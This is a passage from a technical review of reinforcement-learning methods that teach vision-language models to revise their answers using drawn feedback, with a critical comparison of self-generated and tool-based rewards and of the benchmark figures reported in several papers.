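They also tested whether the trained model used the drawing when revising its answer. They kept its first answer fixed and drew one of three boxes on the photograph: its own, the correct one, or the correct one mirrored through the centre of the image. After reinforcement learning, the revised box's average overlap with the correct box, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67 with the model's own box drawn. Drawing the correct box hardly improved this, raising it to 0.68. The mirrored box lowered it to 0.61,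 although the model did not move its answer towards that box.

Several differences could explain why VRRL did better. Qwen3-VL-4B already found four out of five objects in its first attempt, so revision was more likely to spoil a right answer than correct a wrong one. It also had to revise a fixed number of times, whereas a model trained with VRRL could stop. Finally, a path that crosses a hole is easier to recognize as wrong than a box around the wrong motorcycle, which may look fine.

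The VRRL experiments did not test the models with false drawings. The models had the original map and their own list of moves throughout, so they could have rechecked the path without reading the red line. The gains in the mazes show that the models learned to correct themselves when they got drawings, but not that the drawings were necessary.

### The missing comparison

To find out whether seeing its path drawn helps a model learn to correct its errors, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model with the same examples, rewards and number of turns. In a maze task, both copies would see the original map, but one would get its path drawn on the map and the other would get only its list of moves. None of the studies reported here makes this comparison. Mazes would be a good test because Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that generated pictures gave no clear advantage over words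 in maze tasks.

The VRRL experiments include VL-Rethinker as an example of reflection in text, but the researchers tested it as released, without training it on their tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 4.6% on the unfamiliar tables and charts and 3.2% on the larger maps. These low scores may be due more to unfamiliarity with the tasks than to any limit of reflecting in text. The single-turn models were trained on the tasks but never revised their answers. TextCall was trained the same way with and without returned images, but it learned to request crops rather than to correct its own answers.

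Without training, drawing the model's answer left Qwen2.5-VL's scores low and made the boxes far worse, so drawing alone is not enough. A drawing isn't always necessary either, since Sherlock learned to gain from revision with only the original image. Sherlock's average gain was much smaller than VRRL's gain on mazes, but the difference doesn't show how much the drawings contributed, because VRRL trained for one narrow task and Sherlock's average covers eight broad tests.

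### Who decides what to reward

Training needs a way to tell good responses from bad ones. If a model supplies its own rewards, it may make the same errors when checking a response as it made when writing it. *When to Rethink* (2026) notes that most methods use self-verification to improve answers at test time and seldom use it as a training signal.

*Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) compared the two sources of reward. In one version, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rated the quality of its own reasoning from 0 to 1, and in the other, outside tools scored it. An object detector found regions in the image, and a second program measured how well those regions matched the things the model had mentioned. Other tools checked whether each step followed from the last, whether the reasoning supported the answer and whether it was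 repetitive.

| Reward | MMMU | HallusionBench | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.3 | 48.3 | 78.5 |
| Model's own rating | 55.2 | 46.1 | 77.8 |
| Outside tools | 67.6 | 59.4 | 80.6 |

Training with the model's own rating improved its score on MMMU but lowered its scores on HallusionBench and V*. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model which wrongly sees a cat will probably give a high rating to its own statement that there is a cat. Training on that rating then makes the error more likely. A detector that finds no cat would prevent this.

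The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears in the table. The drop on V* is little more than one question out of 191. The table's starting score on HallusionBench, 48.3, is also doubtful, because the paper's main results give that score for the 3-billion-parameter version and 56.0 for this model. If 56.0 is right, the model's own rating lowered the score by 9.9 points instead of 2.2, and the outside tools raised it by 3.4 instead of 11.1. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the object detector. In a separate experiment, removing the reward for matching the image lowered the average on six tests from 81.4 to 78.5, and removing the reward for coherent steps lowered it slightly more, to 78.1.

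Other signals from the model itself can still be useful. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) separates perception from reasoning by having the model first write a self-contained description of the image, and reports better visual reasoning without outside labels for perception. In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal and Mukherjee (2026) rewarded models for attention to regions of the image in physics problems. This reward improved spatial reasoning, and adding it to rewards for format and correct answers raised the average accuracy of one model, Molmo 2. However, most of the accuracy gains came from the external rewards.
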